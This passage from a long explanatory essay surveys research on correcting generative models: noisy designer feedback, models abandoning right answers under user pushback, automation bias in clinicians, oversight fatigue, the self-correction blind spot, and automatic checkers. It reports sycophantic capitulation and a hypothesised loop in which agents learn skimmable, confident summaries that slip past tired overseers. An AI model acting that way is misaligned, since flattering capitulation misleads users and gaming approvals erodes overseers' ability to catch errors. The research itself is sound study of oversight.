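People who correct a model are unreliable in at least four ways. Their edits may make the work worse before improving it, experts may disagree about what to change, a correction may be wrong, and people may miss an error.

Wandering edits, like the designers' early experiments in *Revision Matters*, are the easiest of these to handle. A program could avoid most of this noise by waiting until the designer finishes a change before passing it to the model.

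### Experts who disagree

In a study of interface generation at Apple, Wu and colleagues had 21 designers give feedback on generated web pages in four ways, with ten and a half minutes for each. The designers ranked two pages, wrote comments on a page, marked spots on a screenshot and attached a note to each (the paper calls these marked screenshots "sketches"), or edited the page directly in a design program.

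The researchers then turned the 1,460 annotations into pairs of pages, one better and one worse. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the page as the designer had asked. For direct revisions, the better page was the designer's own version. Six members of the research team chose the better page in a sample of the pairs without knowing which one the designer had preferred.

| Type of feedback | Annotations | Researchers agreed with the designer | Estimated surplus of agreed over disputed pairs |
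|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 49.2% | −17 |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | 22 |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | 49 |
| Direct revisions | 64 | 76.1% | 33 |

Agreement on rankings was no better than chance. The designers ranked pages from the best quarter of the model's output for each description, so the two pages may often have been about equally good, and the low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the designers were careless. The other pairs were easier to judge because they compared a page with an attempt to improve it. The figure for comments also depends on how well the language model carried out vague requests such as improving the "information hierarchy".

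Wu and colleagues trained a separate version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, on each type of feedback. In 405 blind comparisons by the same six researchers, the versions trained on sketches and revisions did better than the original model, and the sketch version did best. Training on comments or rankings did not improve the model and may have made it slightly worse. A version trained with an existing automatic scorer also beat the original, so some of the gain did not require designers.

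The last column of the table shows how the larger number of sketches could offset their lower agreement. It assumes that every pair the researchers agreed on moves the model in the right direction, and that every disputed pair moves it equally far in the wrong one. The 181 sketches then contain about 115 helpful pairs and 66 harmful ones, a surplus of 49. The 64 revisions have a surplus of only 33, although each one is more reliable. The rankings have no surplus, so more of them wouldn't help. Because the designers spent the same time on each type, sketches also produced the largest surplus for the time spent.

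Wu and colleagues offer the offset only as a hypothesis. They could have tested it by training a model on just 64 sketches, but they don't report doing so. A calculation that penalizes inconsistent labels more heavily would put revisions slightly ahead.

People can also disagree without anyone being wrong. If shoppers can't easily find the total on a checkout page, one designer might highlight it with color and another might move it to an emptier part of the screen. Both changes solve the problem, and a model can learn from both. A ranking would force the designers to choose between two pages that may both hide the total. Such differences should do little harm within a single run as long as one person makes the corrections. If a second designer undoes the first one's choices, the model receives conflicting information about the goal.

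### Mistaken pushback on right answers

Users' factual mistakes are more dangerous than their differences in taste. In *Pigeonholing*, a user's wrong suggestion lowered accuracy about as much as mistakes planted in the model's own output did. Other experiments have measured how often models give up a right answer when a user merely objects to it.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model abandoned 41.8 percent of its right answers under pushback, and a small Llama model 43.1 percent. When their answers were wrong, the same pushback led them to the right one only 12.5 and 14.0 percent of the time. If half of such a model's answers are right, a user has to object to wrong answers more than three times as often as to right ones for pushback to fix more answers than it spoils.

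These rates vary widely, even between models of similar size. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback with no content changed 0.8 percent of the eligible answers from Gemma 2 9B, 10.7 percent from Mistral 7B and 38.6 percent from Llama 3.1 8B.

The length of the reply also makes a large difference. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had small open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions and then told them, whether they were right or wrong, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee varied how many tokens the models could write before giving a final answer.

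| Model and questions | Longest reply, in tokens | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
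| OLMo-2 7B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, school science | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

When they had room to reason, both Qwen models gained more from an uninformative objection than they lost. The two results for OLMo-2 are too small to distinguish from chance, but they fit the break-even rule for reviewers, since the model initially got more of the science questions right.

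Reconsidering probably helps most when the model can work out the answer, because more thought can't supply a fact the model never learned. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges in conversational question answering made models drop right answers but didn't lead them to fix wrong ones.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, observed both behaviors in larger commercial models. They replayed short conversations about 760,000 times across 11 models. Most replays included a line of pushback, and matching replays omitted it. Some questions asked for the state of a small program after many rounds of arithmetic, so those questions had a right answer.

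Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback on these questions by calculating again. The share of its replies that showed calculations rose from 15 percent without pushback to between 70 and 91 percent under four of the six polite forms of pushback. Between 85 and 94 percent of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without calculating. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, it changed its answer in 98 percent of the replies that showed no work, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Both models ran without extended reasoning, and using it might have improved the results.

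The wording of the objection also matters, and a model that resists a mistaken user's objection in one wording may accept it in another. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini switched its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 3 points when the user stated the opposite opinion and 15 points when the user mildly questioned the answer.

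Making models more stubborn is a poor solution because it can also make them correct fewer of their own mistakes. Lee altered the internal state of Qwen3-4B so that it never abandoned a right answer, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore distinguishes yielding to a user who gives no evidence from changing a wrong answer when the user gives evidence, and argues that training against the first should preserve the second. *Who Flips?* (2026) suggests that more capable models may be better at keeping their right answers. However, it tested only wrong arguments against right answers, so it can't show whether firmer models would still accept good corrections.

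### Wrong and incomplete edits

A model may or may not change its answer when a person pushes back, but when the person edits the model's text directly, the model continues from the edited text, even if the edit is wrong.

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared correcting a model through chat with editing its answer directly. An automatic critic with access to the right answer identified a serious mistake and suggested a fix. In the chat condition, the model received this feedback and wrote a new answer. In the editing condition, GPT-5 mini stood in for the user, replacing the faulty sentence and deleting later text that seemed to depend on it. The model then continued from the edited text.

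On a set of hard mathematics problems, only 40.6 percent of the simulated editor's edits to answers by Gemma 3 4B were appropriate. The inappropriate edits most often repaired a mistake incompletely or left in text that depended on it. Even so, after nine rounds Gemma had solved 88 percent of the problems with edits and 83 percent with chat messages, up from 49 percent on its first attempt.

The experiment shows that a model can make good use of incomplete corrections if it gets several. It provides less evidence about wrong edits, because the feedback behind the edits came from the correct answer. The scores are also cumulative, so they would not show whether later edits made a correct answer wrong.

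Vaguer feedback also helped. In logic puzzles, the researchers replaced messages such as "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice" with messages that only ruled out Alice. Editing still worked better than chat, probably because it removed the faulty reasoning from the context.

A confidently wrong edit resembles the altered steps that Jia and Mu inserted into models' solutions, which did the most damage on hard questions. People are also more likely to make mistakes on hard questions, so wrong edits may be most common where they would do the most damage.

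Tyen and colleagues came closest to varying how often corrections are wrong. In a further test, they had PaLM 2 restart its solutions from a step marked as the first mistake, but the marked location was correct only some of the time and was otherwise a randomly chosen wrong one. On most tasks, the share of wrong answers the model repaired exceeded the share of right answers it spoiled once about 60 to 70 percent of the locations were correct.

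That threshold applies only if the model starts with as many right answers as wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues give an example from the task of tracking shuffled objects, in which every error location was correct. Restarting would have raised an initial accuracy of 50 percent to 68.6 percent but lowered one of 99 percent to 92.8 percent, because some solutions reached the right answer despite a faulty step. These figures are rough because the task had only 45 initially right solutions.

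The test also covered only one correction per solution, and it varied the correction's location but not its content. Nobody seems to have varied the error rate of human corrections over several rounds of generation, which would be necessary to estimate directly how much noise is tolerable.

### Errors the person never notices

People can't correct errors they don't notice, and errors may be harder to notice when the system has usually been right. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 participants. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

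Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system for each. The researchers said the system had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests. In fact, they had edited its recommendations so that 90 percent were right in the first ten cases, 60 percent in the next ten, 50 percent in the third ten and none in the last ten.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first ten cases to 58 percent in the last ten. Every recommendation in the last ten cases was wrong, yet participants agreed with 42 percent of them. They overrode the system often enough to be more accurate than it was from the second group of cases on, but they were less accurate than participants who had not yet seen its recommendation. Afterwards, only 12.5 percent reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly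 about changes, the figure rose to 37.5 percent.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the recommendation, a step meant to make them think for themselves. It didn't help overall, and in the last ten cases this group scored 52 percent, compared with 65 percent for the others. The first group's confidence in their initial judgments had fallen over the trial, although those judgments had not become less accurate.

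The trial tested how people judge a classifier's advice on separate cases. Participants didn't edit generated text, and a missed error had no effect on the next recommendation. The cases also became less reliable in the same order for everyone, and in the last ten the sound and its picture came from different recordings, so the researchers can't tell how much each change contributed.

In another trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians trained in the use of AI worked on diagnostic cases with advice written by a language model. Those who received error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. Training in AI therefore didn't prevent them from accepting mistakes in generated text. The physicians didn't send corrections back to the model, so this trial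 doesn't show how a missed error affects later output either.

How a model revises its work can make errors easier or harder to catch. Choi and colleagues asked 15 people who had written papers in English to refine generated summaries of papers they knew. Participants rated direct editing above chat feedback on all five questions, and the difference was largest for fatigue. After each chat message, they had to reread a completely new draft, and they complained that the model changed parts they hadn't mentioned or undid edits they had already accepted. They rated a mix of both methods highest.

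### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing software agents makes people worse at catching errors over time.

They argue that an agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than its user can read them, and asks for approval so often that users tire and start approving without looking closely. Because the agent does most of the work, users also practice the underlying task less and gradually lose the skills they need to recognize a mistake. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to take over when a system fails as the system becomes more capable.

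Training could then make the problem worse. If developers count approvals as signs of success, a tired user's quick approval rewards the agent as much as a careful approval does. Agents may learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next error harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility but do not demonstrate it in a deployed system.

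Their other evidence is uneven. Research on automation supports the claim that people monitor reliable systems poorly, and the later heart-sound trial is consistent with it. But much of the evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts, and the brain-activity study they cite was about essay writing. To show that overseers decline, researchers would have to track how many errors the same people catch over months.

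Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers or employers could plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the overseer catches. An overseer who misses several in a row could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. These tests would also provide the miss rates needed for theoretical models of correction. Other proposals include rotating people between tasks, having them regularly work without AI, and grouping related actions into a single review. Grouped reviews take less of the overseer's attention but leave early errors in place for longer.

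They also suggest that people record their own view before seeing the agent's. A version of this didn't improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial. Schlicker and colleagues note that it might still help people keep their diagnostic skills, which a one-session trial can't show.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Mitchell and colleagues, but they answer three objections themselves. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They respond that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions within a plan already running. This explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but not why people couldn't get better at it with practice.

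Mitchell and colleagues agree with critics that clearer explanations and better logs are necessary, but question whether these will solve the problem. They point out that people rarely read explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more because of them. Better tools also don't reduce the hours people work.

Some people expect better-aligned systems to need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that such systems don't exist yet, and that training on human preferences relies on the same judgments that fatigue may be degrading. The second point holds only if developers train on those judgments without checking them against an independent measure of whether the work was right.

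### Which kinds of noise are tolerable

Edits that wander before settling are tolerable if the model receives only the finished changes, and so are disagreements about style if one person guides each run. We can roughly compare missed errors and wrong corrections using the hypothetical 100-step run, with a reviewer who checks the work every 20 steps.

| Reviewer | Errors expected over 100 steps |
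|---|---|
| None | 4.3 |
| Repairs every contaminated run | 1.8 |
| Overlooks half of contaminated runs, at random | 2.6 |
| Repairs every contaminated run but spoils one clean run in ten | 2.6, including the reviewer's own errors |
| Never recognizes half of all errors | 3.6 |

Spoiling one in ten clean runs with a wrong correction does about as much damage here as missing the errors in half of the contaminated runs. Wrong corrections are therefore less tolerable than missed errors, especially when the model is usually right and most reviewed runs are clean. They do less harm if the model can check a correction by reworking the problem, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did in arithmetic.

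Random oversights are fairly harmless because the reviewer may catch the same error 20 steps later. A blind spot is much worse because the same reviewer will keep missing the error while it causes others. The heart-sound trial suggests that people's oversights are not random, because participants tended to miss errors that the system presented as right answers. More frequent checks by the same person would do little about such errors, but a second reviewer with different blind spots, or an automatic test that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, could catch some of them.

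## Why automatic correction has not replaced the human

An automatic test could in principle take over a reviewer's work, because it doesn't get tired and won't necessarily miss the same errors as its user. That work consists of four tasks, and a method that does one well can fail at another.

| Task | In the auction sum | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Suspect that the solution contains an error | The model accepts 484,000 without checking |
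| Locate | Identify the addition as the faulty step | The model redoes the multiplication, which was right |
| Repair | Write 482,000 in both places and change nothing else | The model corrects the sum but not the answer line |
| Stop | Leave the solution alone once it is right | The model revises 482,000 into something else |

### Early tests without outside help

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for revision that relies only on the model's own abilities. The model answers, writes feedback on its answer, and answers again. On 200 school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 got 191 right at first and 178 after two rounds of self-correction.

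The researchers then repeated the test with an answer key that stopped the process as soon as an answer was right. The key showed only whether an answer was right, not where an error was or how to fix it. With this help, GPT-4 corrected four of its nine wrong answers and could not change those that were already right, so it finished with 195 correct. On multiple-choice questions, the same key raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to 89.7 percent, but there it also lets a model guess until it is right.

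Using more copies of the model didn't make up for the missing information. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers, producing nine responses in total, they reached 83.0 percent accuracy. A majority vote among nine separate responses reached 88.2 percent.

Kamoi and colleagues' 2024 survey found no earlier work in which a model improved its answers on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model. They found that correction did work when reliable outside feedback was available or when developers had trained a model for correction on a large scale. Nearly all progress since then has come from one of these two sources.

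### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it fails to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these cases by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Asked for 1 + 1, a model whose reply already began with "The answer is 3" ended its turn without correcting it. When that sentence was in the user's message instead, the model identified the error and gave the right answer.

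Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

The self-correction blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, so these models recovered from an error in their own reply only about a third as often as from the same error in a user's message. Models trained to reason had a small blind spot or none.

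The likely cause is the training data. In five common collections of example conversations, the typical reply contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical reply contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 replies from one of these two collections. The model's blind spot on school arithmetic fell from 97 to 35 percent, although almost none of the new examples were mathematical.

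Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 percent without any training. Without its thinking mode, Qwen3-32B went from 4.5 percent correct answers to 79.3 percent, compared with 89.4 percent in thinking mode. But a user who added "Wait" to every reply would sometimes prompt the model to revise a correct one. The test doesn't measure how often that would do harm, because every question in it came with an error.

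The blind spot also explains less about natural errors than about planted ones. When Tsui moved errors that models had made and left uncorrected into the user's message, the models corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them. This is a lower bound on the errors they had the knowledge to catch, because they may have missed others for the same reason as before. But it suggests that a person who only repeats a model's answer back to it will achieve little, and a program can do that equally well.

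Errors can also be detected from a model's internal activations, but in one study this led to few corrections. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained small classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 2B as it added three-digit numbers with known sums. The classifiers predicted with over 90 percent accuracy whether the first digit of the model's answer would be right, and their accuracy was still above 80 percent on worked solutions to word problems. When the model redid the steps that a classifier had flagged, it spoiled none of the right steps but fixed at most 11 percent of the wrong ones.

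### A spectral theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from the mathematics of the network. Their argument has five steps:

1. At step t, a list of numbers hₜ represents the model's internal state. The matrix Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ describes how a small change in one state alters the next.
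2. The product of these matrices over T steps, F, describes how an early disturbance has changed by the end.
3. The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, applying F again and again shrinks any disturbance to nothing. If ρ is above 1, some disturbances grow.
4. The paper claims that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then grows until the model's predictions agree with it.
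5. A word such as "Wait" also disturbs the state, by a relative amount κ. The paper claims that the word restores correction exactly when κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

A disturbance that grows from step to step is a reasonable picture of error reinforcement, but the paper doesn't show that it causes the blind spot. The proof of step 4 treats a user's error as fixed text and a model's error as a disturbance of the internal state. In Tsui's experiment, both errors were fixed text and only the label marking whose turn it was differed, and the theory leaves that label out.

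Step 5 has a plainer fault, because its proof derives κ < (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), the reverse of the stated condition. The threshold is also zero or negative when ρ is at least 1, so any word would pass it in the models that have the blind spot according to step 4. Petrova and Vejsiu explain the effect of "Wait" using ρ = 0.95, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot.

The reported measurements don't make up for this. The paper gives 64.5 percent as the average blind spot of its four text models before any correction, but its own figures for those models average about 36 percent. The 64.5 percent figure is Tsui's average for 14 models. The paper's 6.9 percent result for "Wait" equals Tsui's 64.5 percent reduced by Tsui's 89.3 percent. The paper also describes its improvements as consistent with a "guideline for theoretical papers", although measurements are not normally judged by such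 a guideline.

Tsui's own evidence on the mechanism is more convincing, though it covers only two small models. Tsui averaged the difference between a model's internal states when an error was in the user's turn and when it was in the model's own reply, which gave a direction that represents whose turn the error is in. When Tsui shifted the models' states along this direction, towards the user's turn, they generally corrected more of the errors in their own replies, while a random shift of the same size usually had little effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the state in this direction, so it must work in some other way that nobody has yet identified.

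### Wrong instructions and failed repairs

*LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the failure in automatic correction of generated pictures comes from diagnosis and how much from repair. A critic, a model that reads images and text, compares a picture with the request and writes an instruction such as "add two more handbags". A separate model, the editor, then changes the picture. The critic has to detect and locate errors and decide when to leave a picture alone, while the editor only has to make the repair.

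The researchers used the same pictures and editor throughout and changed only the source of the instructions. In one condition, they turned the benchmark's verdict on each picture into a correct instruction, a form of oracle feedback. The table shows how many faulty pictures each source repaired and how many correct ones it spoiled. The older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, had produced 1,324 faulty pictures and 888 correct ones, and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 had produced 644 faulty and 1,568 correct.

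| Source of the instruction | Repaired, older generator | Spoiled, older generator | Repaired, newer generator | Spoiled, newer generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same general instruction every time | 246 | 63 | not reported | not reported |
| Untrained critic | 226 | 23 | 59 | 11 |
| Trained critic | 420 | 18 | 109 | 16 |
| Benchmark's verdict | 512 | 0 | 209 | 0 |

Feedback from the untrained critic repaired fewer pictures than a general instruction to make the picture match the request. The critic's advantage was that it left 89 percent of the correct pictures alone. It was much weaker at locating errors, naming the right error and object in only 39 percent of the faulty pictures. When a picture contained too few objects, it produced instructions to remove objects 84 times and to add objects 33 times.

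Agarwal and colleagues then trained the critic on verdicts about other pictures. After training, it gave a fully correct diagnosis for 71 percent of the faulty pictures, up from 33 percent, and nearly doubled the number of repairs. At run time, it used only the picture and the request.

Even with correct instructions, the editor failed on 61 percent of the older generator's faulty pictures and 68 percent of the newer one's. It was worst at correcting the number of objects, repairing 38 of 201 pictures. In more than half of its failures on the older generator's pictures, it did not add a missing object. A second editor failed about as often.

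A person who writes perfect instructions for such an editor would therefore face nearly the same limit. They might do better by rewording an instruction after a failed attempt, which the experiment didn't allow, or by editing the picture directly. Both generators refine a whole picture instead of building it piece by piece, so the experiment concerns the division of labor in correction and doesn't address how errors grow.

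### Methods that improved correction

The most direct remedy for irreversible generation is to let the model revise what it has written. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model repeatedly returns to a window of recent text and may replace tokens there before it continues. After further training for this on 100 billion tokens, a model with 8 billion parameters scored about 10 percent higher in relative terms on reasoning and coding tests, which is equivalent to a rise from 50 to 55 percent. However, the model cannot correct an error once the window has moved past it.

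Other researchers teach models to correct longer passages. Training a model to imitate recorded corrections works poorly because the recorded mistakes differ from its own, much as in exposure bias. According to *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), SCoRe (2024) instead uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts over several turns. The trained model needs no outside help, but the reward during training has to come from something that can distinguish better answers from worse ones.

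The 2026 paper trains a model to correct individual steps, in two stages. In the first, the model is given a correct partial solution and learns to prefer a right next step over a wrong one. In the second, the partial solution ends in a wrong step, and the model learns to prefer a continuation that flags and corrects the error over one that ignores it. One version adds GPT-4o's explanations of the errors.

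Across seven models and four sets of mostly mathematical problems, the second stage raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points over the first stage alone. Gains over the original models are larger, up to 5.4 points, but most of that 5.4-point gain came from the first stage, which doesn't teach correction. The second stage also adds training time, so even its own gains may not come entirely from learning to correct.

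*IntroSVG* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest contrast with the layout experiment. Its model writes code for a drawing, and a program turns the code into an image. The same model then scores the image, generates criticism and suggestions, and revises the code. The process stops at a score of 9.5 or after three rounds.

| Round | FID |
|---|---|
| First draft | 29.76 |
| 1 | 28.69 |
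| 2 | 27.65 |
| 3 | 26.18 |

The two studies can be compared by trend but not by score. The layout model's FID was no better after three rounds, while this model's improved in every round. The layout model was given only its starting layout and had never been trained to critique one. So feeding a model its own work does not always produce an echo chamber.

The drawing model's training included about 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o and reference drawings showing what each revised draft should have looked like. These references came from the same collections as the test drawings, so some of the improvement may be due to matching their style.

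Wang and colleagues report that general models improved in the same loop without special training, but this evidence is weaker because the paper gives two different scores without revision for both Grok-4 and GPT-5. Grok-4 improved from 41.39 to 32.85 over three rounds (lower is better), but its other score without revision is 33.07, which would reduce the improvement to 0.22 points. GPT-5 improved by 3.2 points, but its two scores without revision differ by 1.8.

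A fourth approach leaves the model unchanged and adds a checker. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that picks out equations as a model writes them and tests each by substituting numbers. If the two sides differ, the program deletes whatever followed the equation and writes a sentence in the model's voice to say that the line above is wrong, give the two conflicting values and announce another try. The model then has to find the right step itself.

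| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers interrupted | Gain among answers with a detectable error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% | 6.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% | 6.4 |

Accuracy did not clearly change on answers without a detectable error, which suggests the checker did little harm. Most of Qwen3-30B's gain came from problems it could already solve on some attempts. The checker detected and located errors but added no knowledge of how to solve a problem. It can't detect a misread question or a valid calculation that rests on a false assumption.

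Each check took about 25 milliseconds and ran while the model kept writing. This makes it practical to check every equation, which would be far too slow for a person. But the inserted sentence begins with "Wait", which had a large effect in Tsui's test. Elimelech and colleagues didn't test "Wait" without the details of the error, so they can't say how much each contributed.

These four methods differ in when they receive outside information.

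| Method | Outside information in training | Outside information at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Gat and colleagues | Text for further training | None |
| Step-level training | Pairs of right and wrong steps, with GPT-4o's explanations in one version | None |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o's critiques and preferences, reference drawings | The image that the code produces |
| Elimelech and colleagues | None | Results from an algebra program |

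Much of the information that automatic correction relies on had to come from a person or system that could recognize a good result. Once the model is trained or the checker is built, though, no person has to be present during the run.

### Eleven days with a proof checker

Checking isolated equations helps a little, but checking every step of an argument can help far more. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the work took eleven days and produced 13 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The agents followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's proof, so they didn't have to discover the overall argument.

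The finished proof depends on about 29,500 smaller theorems. Without a checker, errors would have compounded over a proof this long. If each theorem had an independent 99.99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about 5 percent.

Lean prevents this because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. The agents arranged the work as a tree, with each theorem proved from the ones below it. If an agent added a false statement, no one could prove it, and the theorem at the top would stay open until an agent replaced that statement. Mistakes could therefore waste time but not end up in the finished proof.

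Lean doesn't identify false statements in advance, so the agents also checked one another's statements before trying to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, describes a false lemma that passed one agent's review on the last day. Another agent then found a counterexample by working out a case that the reviewer had only argued about. That evening, an agent that had approved a different false claim recognized its mistake after another agent objected. Reviews between models were useful but unreliable, which the project could tolerate because Lean made the final check on the proofs.

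The people involved wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish one of the main supporting theorems soon. Their most important correction came between runs and changed the way the agents worked rather than anything they had written. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively, so the researchers moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that records every statement and the other statements it depends on.

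Where a reliable checker exists, agents can now correct themselves through far more steps than a person could review, so it would be wrong to call automatic correction unsolved in general.

### What a checker of taste would have to know

One line was enough for the proof because it fully specified what the people wanted. A separate program confirmed that the line matched the standard statement of the theorem, since Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. A request for "a login screen", however, leaves nearly everything unspecified. A program can check that no buttons overlap and that the screen has a password field, but to choose between two tidy screens, it would need information about the app's users, the rest of its design and the client's dislikes.

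The client could write down some of this information but hasn't. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* gives an example from a test of writing under set constraints. In earlier work, self-correction had raised the score from 44 to 67 percent, but the feedback instructions described the task more fully than the original request did. With the full description in the original request, the first attempt scored 81.8 percent, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

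In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi discusses advice on using Claude Fable 5 that takes the same approach, telling users to give the model criteria to check its results against. The user still supplies the intent, but before the run instead of during it.

People often recognize good work without being able to state the criteria. Developers can instead train a critic on example judgments, but the critic learns the judgment of whoever or whatever provided them. For the drawing model, GPT-4o provided them. In the Apple study of interface designers, other people agreed with a designer's ranking of two pages only about half the time, so a critic trained on one designer's rankings could easily mislead another designer's client.

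A learned critic can also drift towards whatever its automatic evaluator rewards. Agarwal and colleagues used the same object detector to train and test their picture critic. By the detector's count, the trained critic corrected 9.0 percentage points more of the pictures than the untrained one. One person then checked samples of the repairs without knowing which method had made them, and rejected many that the detector had accepted. Adjusting for those judgments reduced the advantage to about 3.4 points. The samples were small, and other automatic judges confirmed that the trained critic was better, but only the human check showed that the gain might be smaller.

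Models may be getting better at taste. Boris Cherny, who created the programming tool Claude Code at Anthropic, credits Fable 5 with judgment and taste that earlier models lacked, though this is one employee's impression of his company's product. Even excellent general taste would only reflect what people tend to like, and a particular client may want something else. Answering a question takes less of the client's time than making a correction, but Gulati and colleagues found that agents often fail to ask.

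Sometimes people do not yet know what they want, so a checker cannot find out by asking them. The designers in *Revision Matters* discovered what they wanted by trying things and undoing them, and no checker could have known their final choice at the start.
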